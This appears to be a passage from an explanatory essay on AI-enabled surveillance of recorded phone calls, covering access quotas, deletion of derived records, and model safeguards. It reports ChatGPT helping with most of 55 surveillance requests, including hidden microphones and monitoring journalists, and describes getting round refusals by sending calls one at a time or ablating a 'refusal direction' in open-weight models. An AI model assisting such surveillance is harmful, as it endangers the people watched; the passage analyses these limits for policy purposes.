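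Software can also limit how many calls an agency opens. Suppose the court's computer releases no more than 10,000 calls a year from an archive of ten million. At that rate the agency would need a thousand years to open them all. The limit has to count every call that a language model reads, since the model can open thousands to answer one question. It also has to cover transcription and indexing, or the agency could make the whole archive searchable first and then use its quota on the results. Such a strict limit would make the archive much less useful, and an agency facing an urgent threat would ask for exceptions. If the agency alone controls the software, it can raise the limit in seconds by changing a setting, whereas a shortage of human listeners took years to overcome.

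Deletion protects people from future governments as well as the present one, because no one can recover a call once every copy is gone. But machine review creates more records to delete. An agency that deletes a recording may still have its transcript, a summary, a profile based on it and the vectors that make it searchable by meaning. Although the vectors are lists of numbers, John Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that software could reconstruct short passages from them, recovering 92% of 32-token texts exactly. A deletion rule therefore has to cover everything that software made from a call. One practical method is to encrypt all of it under a single key and destroy the key. An inspector can check that the agency's system has done this, but ruling out that someone made a copy earlier is much harder.

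### Models that refuse to help

A language model can refuse to take part in surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how often ChatGPT does, using 55 plain requests that made no attempt to trick the model. Each was sent once, in a fresh session on the public website, between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60%), and only 24 of the 55 responses mentioned any legal or ethical concern.

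ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about surveillance infrastructure, including one for hidden microphones in an apartment. It designed a system that reads employees' email and Slack messages for signs that they may resign, and another that monitors journalists and activists and recommends follow-up action against each. It refused more of the requests to plan automated surveillance, helping with two of seven.

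The requests weren't a representative sample, so 60% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. One person judged all the answers, though ratings from two language models mostly matched those judgements. Some requests described work that can be legitimate, such as planning a camera network, and an engineer could find much of this information elsewhere. Hussain argues that the added risk comes from having ChatGPT assemble and adapt the information in one conversation, which would help an unskilled person or a poor state more than the NSA.

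A model that refused all 55 requests could still process intercepted calls. Requests to summarise recorded conversations are common, and an agency can make one without explaining its purpose. If the agency submits one call at a time, each request contains a single conversation, such as two sisters talking about their father's debts, and nothing in it indicates that another ten million calls are waiting.

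The company that runs an AI model is better placed to notice when a customer uses it for surveillance, because the company can see patterns across an account. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. With this safeguard, the company checks its customers' conversations, and the safeguard is weaker when a government's contract prevents the company from seeing how the government uses the model.

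Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer can't see what the copy does, cut off its user or recall it. Refusals are also easy to remove. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal calculations, and that blocking this direction made the models answer most harmful requests while barely affecting their other abilities. An agency wouldn't need the most capable model to transcribe, label and summarise calls, which are among the easier tasks for language models. Refusals therefore make monitoring harder mainly for people who depend on a commercial chatbot, such as a stalker or a small employer, and for agencies that want the best models for more difficult analysis. They do little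 to stop a state that has its own computers and an archive of recorded calls it can already listen to.
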